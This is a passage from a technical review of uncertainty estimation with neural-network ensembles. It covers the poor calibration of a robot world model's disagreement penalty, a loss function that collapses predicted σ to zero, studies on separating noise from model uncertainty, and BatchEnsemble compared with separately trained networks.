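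A follow-up version, RWM-U, has five output heads, each with its own mean and σ. It subtracts the standard deviation of the five means from the control program's reward to keep the program away from situations that the simulator probably predicts badly.

Singh rebuilt the network, confirmed that its outputs and gradients were identical to those of the published code, and then tested the published network on ten recorded episodes of walking. The release does not specify the network's training data, which may have included these episodes, so the network could perform worse on new ones.

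At 100 steps, the disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the error. But only 4.6% of the true values lay within one standard deviation of the prediction, with the standard deviation taken from the disagreement. A calibrated Gaussian would have 68% in that range.

The correlation of 0.90 somewhat overstates how well disagreement predicts error. Errors grow during a simulated run, so anything else that grows with time will correlate with them. When Singh held the run and the number of steps fixed, the correlation was 0.42, with a 95% interval from 0.32 to 0.58. From 8 steps onwards, disagreement still ranked errors better than a plain count of steps did.

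The disagreement fell further short of the error as the run went on. To cover 68% of the true values, one would have to multiply it by 6.6 after one step, by 31 after 100 steps and by 42 after 368. Checking only one step ahead would therefore have greatly understated the problem at the run length the control program uses. A constant shortfall would not matter much, because the program's designers could give the penalty a larger weight, but no single weight can make up for a factor that rises from 6.6 to 31 within a run. Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, an earlier report on the same network, notes that RWM-U's developers claimed that disagreement follows the trend of the error, not that it gives calibrated intervals.

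Singh found several reasons for the shortfall:

- The disagreement was already too small after one step, before any errors could accumulate.
- The five heads share the layers that process the robot's recent history. About 89% of each member's parameters are the same as every other member's, so the heads can disagree only about what the shared layers have kept. Five separately trained networks were 2.0 times better calibrated at 100 steps, though still far too confident.
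- The published code feeds the average of the five predictions back to every head at each step. The disagreement after 100 steps therefore shows only how the heads differ over one more step from the same history. Letting each head continue from its own predictions raised coverage from 4.6% to 33%.

Rescaling partly fixed the problem. Singh used nine episodes to fit a separate scaling factor for each run length, then tested the factors on the tenth. Coverage at one σ came within ten percentage points of the target at all six lengths tested, but coverage at two σ was still only 84% at 100 steps because the errors had heavy tails. Rescaling gave mixed results on episodes that a network had certainly not seen.

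### A loss that always drives σ to zero

Adding the heads' own σ values, as the ensemble formula requires, would not have helped. Singh found that the heads' errors were on average 1,827 times as large as the σ they stated after one step, and 11,683 times as large after 100 steps. The fault was in the loss. Instead of the NLL, the code draws a random value from the predicted Gaussian and computes its squared error. If ε is a draw from a standard Gaussian, the expected loss is

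$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\mu+\sigma\varepsilon-y)^2\big] = (\mu-y)^2+\sigma^2$$

This loss is smallest at σ = 0, however large the error is. It therefore shrinks σ even where the network predicts badly, whereas the NLL collapses σ only when the network fits its training points almost exactly. The RWM-U paper interprets the small values as a sign that the robot's motion contains little noise, but the loss would have produced them for any robot.

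Singh tested the loss on artificial data whose noise varied 25-fold across the inputs. The predicted σ was 22 times too small and did not follow the noise. The code contains an unused option to train with the Gaussian likelihood, and with that option the level of σ was 0.98 of the true noise.

On the robot data, the likelihood loss stopped the collapse, but the predicted σ was still much too small and almost the same for every input, so it could not rank the errors. A tiny σ in a published model is a reason to check the code for the loss, but correcting the loss may not be enough.

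### Do the two parts measure noise and model uncertainty?

If the names were accurate, the average predicted variance would follow the noise in the data and not depend on how the networks disagree. Valdenegro-Toro and Saromo Mori (2022) tested this in *A Deeper Look into Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Disentanglement*, using 1,000 points generated from x·sin(x) with noise that grows with x. They trained the networks on x between 0 and 10 and examined the predictions up to x = 15.

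The true noise continues to grow beyond 10, but the noise predicted by the five-network ensemble stayed constant there. The noise predicted by a single mean-variance network kept rising, although nothing in its training data required this.

The disagreement also depended on the loss. Outside the training range, it was small when the ensemble used the ordinary NLL and larger when it used the β-NLL with β = 0.5. This is probably because σ sets the weight of each point when a network learns its mean, so changing how training treats σ also changes the predictions. Valdenegro-Toro and Saromo Mori still judged ensembles the best overall at separating the two parts, ahead of dropout and two other methods. For regression, they based this judgement on plots of a single curve.

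For image classifiers, the total uncertainty is the entropy of the average predicted probabilities. Subtracting the average entropy of the individual predictions, which represents noise, leaves a measure of disagreement. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, computed both parts for 12 methods on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The rank correlation between the two parts was at least 0.78 for every method and reached 0.99, so images with high noise estimates tended to have high disagreement too.

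Some correlation is unavoidable because ambiguous images are rarer in the training data and so are less well learned. Mucsányi and colleagues estimated that this accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45. They also found a correlation of only 0.15 between an ordinary classifier's confidence and a separate measure of distance from the training data. Most of the overlap therefore seems to come from the formula rather than the dataset.

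A 2026 paper by Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando, *Position* (not the 2025 paper of that name), found the same dependence. They trained five classifiers on CIFAR-10 and mixed photographs of house numbers into the test images. Disagreement rose steadily with the noise estimate and was not systematically higher on the house numbers. When they withheld the most uncertain images first, ranking by disagreement gave the worst results, and ranking by the noise estimate did better.

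Disagreement can miss unfamiliar images for two reasons. If all the classifiers confidently give the same wrong answer, both their disagreement and their individual uncertainty are low. Disagreement measured by entropy also cannot exceed the natural logarithm of the number of classifiers, which is 1.61 for five, so images with very different degrees of unfamiliarity can get similar scores.

The entropy limit does not apply to the variance formula for regression, because the squared distance between predictions can be any size. The high correlations may not hold in regression either, because a mean-variance network predicts σ with a separate output, whereas a classifier's noise estimate and disagreement come from the same probabilities. Confident shared errors are as much a problem in regression as in classification.

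### Cases where the two parts behave as intended

The best argument for keeping the parts separate is that they can respond differently to new kinds of input. In *Uncertainty-Aware Longitudinal Forecasting of Alzheimer's Disease Progression Using Deep Learning*, Hariharan, Gowda and Anala (2026) trained five networks on data from a North American patient study and applied them, without further training, to 300 patients from another study. The networks forecast two clinical scores and the volume of the hippocampus, a part of the brain that shrinks with the disease.

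Disagreement was 1.21 to 1.47 times as high on the second group, while the predicted noise was only 0.98 to 1.09 times as high. Within that group, disagreement was also somewhat useful for ranking errors. Its rank correlation with the size of the error in the predicted diagnosis was 0.32, and the 30% of records with the most disagreement contained about 61% of the wrong diagnoses.

This supports the intended reading, with reservations. The second study lacked several cognitive measurements, so Hariharan and colleagues replaced them with averages from the training data, which they think made disagreement rise less than it otherwise would have. They also did not measure the true noise in the second group, so the steady noise estimate could be correct or could have missed a change in the noise.

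In the first study, predicted noise and disagreement between models rose together. For one of the clinical scores, the predicted noise (as a standard deviation) was 0.58 for healthy people, 0.90 for people with mild impairment and 1.29 for people with dementia. Disagreement was 0.12, 0.60 and 0.96 for the same groups. Sicker patients may truly be both less predictable and less well represented in the data, or the formula may not separate the two causes.

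The evidence from a spacecraft is less clear. In *Attribution and Uncertainty Behavior of Learned Residual Gyro Correction for Gyro-Stellar Estimation*, De Lucas Alvarez, Laux and colleagues (2026) trained five networks to correct gyroscope drift, then added simulated sensor faults of increasing strength. Disagreement between the networks rose on faulty readings, with little overlap between its values for normal and faulty readings. The predicted noise also rose, but with more overlap. Part of that rise could be correct, since some faults added sensor noise, but the predicted noise became too large for the errors as the faults grew, so its scale was also unreliable. The paper gives conflicting accounts of whether the networks encountered such faults during training.

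In a third case, disagreement rose only when the errors did. In *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble*, Blørstad, Mostein and colleagues (2026) moved the most extreme 2.5% at each end of two important input variables from the training data to the test data. For California house values, the disagreement among ten separate networks rose from 0.001 to 0.386, and the average predicted variance rose from 0.010 to 0.031. On a small diabetes dataset, neither measure changed much, and neither did the accuracy of the predictions.

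These studies suggest that a rise in disagreement is worth investigating, even if the predicted noise has risen too. They give much less reason to take the size of either quantity literally. One can test whether separating the two is useful for a particular network by comparing how well disagreement, predicted noise, and their total each rank the errors on held-out data similar to what the network will see in use.

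### The cost of several networks, and cheaper substitutes

An ensemble of M separate networks takes M times as much training, storage and computation as one network. Sharing layers reduces the storage. In Singh's tests, the simulator with five output heads had 2.0 million parameters and took 1.8 milliseconds per prediction on a 2017 laptop, compared with 1.4 million parameters and 1.0 milliseconds for the single network. Training still took about 4.5 hours, compared with less than one hour for the single network. The shared layers also reduced the disagreement, as described above.

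BatchEnsemble shares most of the weights in every layer instead of sharing whole layers. All members use one weight matrix W, and member k multiplies the layer's inputs by its own vector r_k and the outputs by its own vector s_k. The member's weights are therefore

$$W^{(k)}_{ij} = r_{k,i}\,W_{ij}\,s_{k,j}$$

Each member also has its own bias vector. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, and ten members add 30,000 parameters, or 3%. Ten separate networks would need ten million weights for that layer.

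Blørstad and colleagues compared ten-member versions of both against dropout and a single network. The table shows the results for the shifted California test, in which the target was scaled to the range 0 to 1. The squared errors are approximate because they come from rounded RMSE values.

| Method | Parameters | Total predicted variance | Part due to disagreement | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
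| One network | 1,410 | 0.044 | 0 | 0.29 |
| Dropout | 1,410 | 0.226 | 0.176 | 0.29 |
| BatchEnsemble | 3,704 | 0.111 | 0.073 | 0.03 |
| Ten separate networks | 14,100 | 0.417 | 0.386 | 0.03 |

BatchEnsemble has about a quarter of the parameters of the ten separate networks but predicted as accurately. Both were far more accurate than a single network under this shift. Their NLL there was also similar, with the separate networks slightly better. On unshifted California data, the separate networks ranked the errors better among the 30% to 65% of predictions with the smallest σ.

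The single network's predicted variance was about 7 times too small on average, and that of the ten separate networks was about 13 times too large. By the earlier identity, the average squared error of the ten individual networks must be about 0.03 + 0.386, or 0.42, which is almost exactly their total predicted variance. The ensemble's predicted variance was too large because it matched the squared error of a typical member, and the average of the ten predictions had a much smaller error.

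These averages probably depend on a few extreme inputs. The single network had the best interval coverage on the California data, with and without the shift, which would be surprising if its σ were several times too small on most inputs.

Blørstad and colleagues say that BatchEnsemble reduces training and prediction time, but they report no times. BatchEnsemble certainly saves memory. The saving in computation is less certain because each input still passes through the shared matrix once per member, although a graphics processor can do these passes in parallel.

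The networks in these tests were also very small, with two hidden layers of 32 units for the house values. On images, a 2026 study by Zamyatin and colleagues found BatchEnsemble clearly worse than separate networks in both accuracy and uncertainty. Blørstad and colleagues suspect that the members can't differ enough in image networks because these networks already reuse the same weights across a picture. They acknowledge that this does not explain why BatchEnsemble also did worse in an ordinary network trained on handwritten digits.
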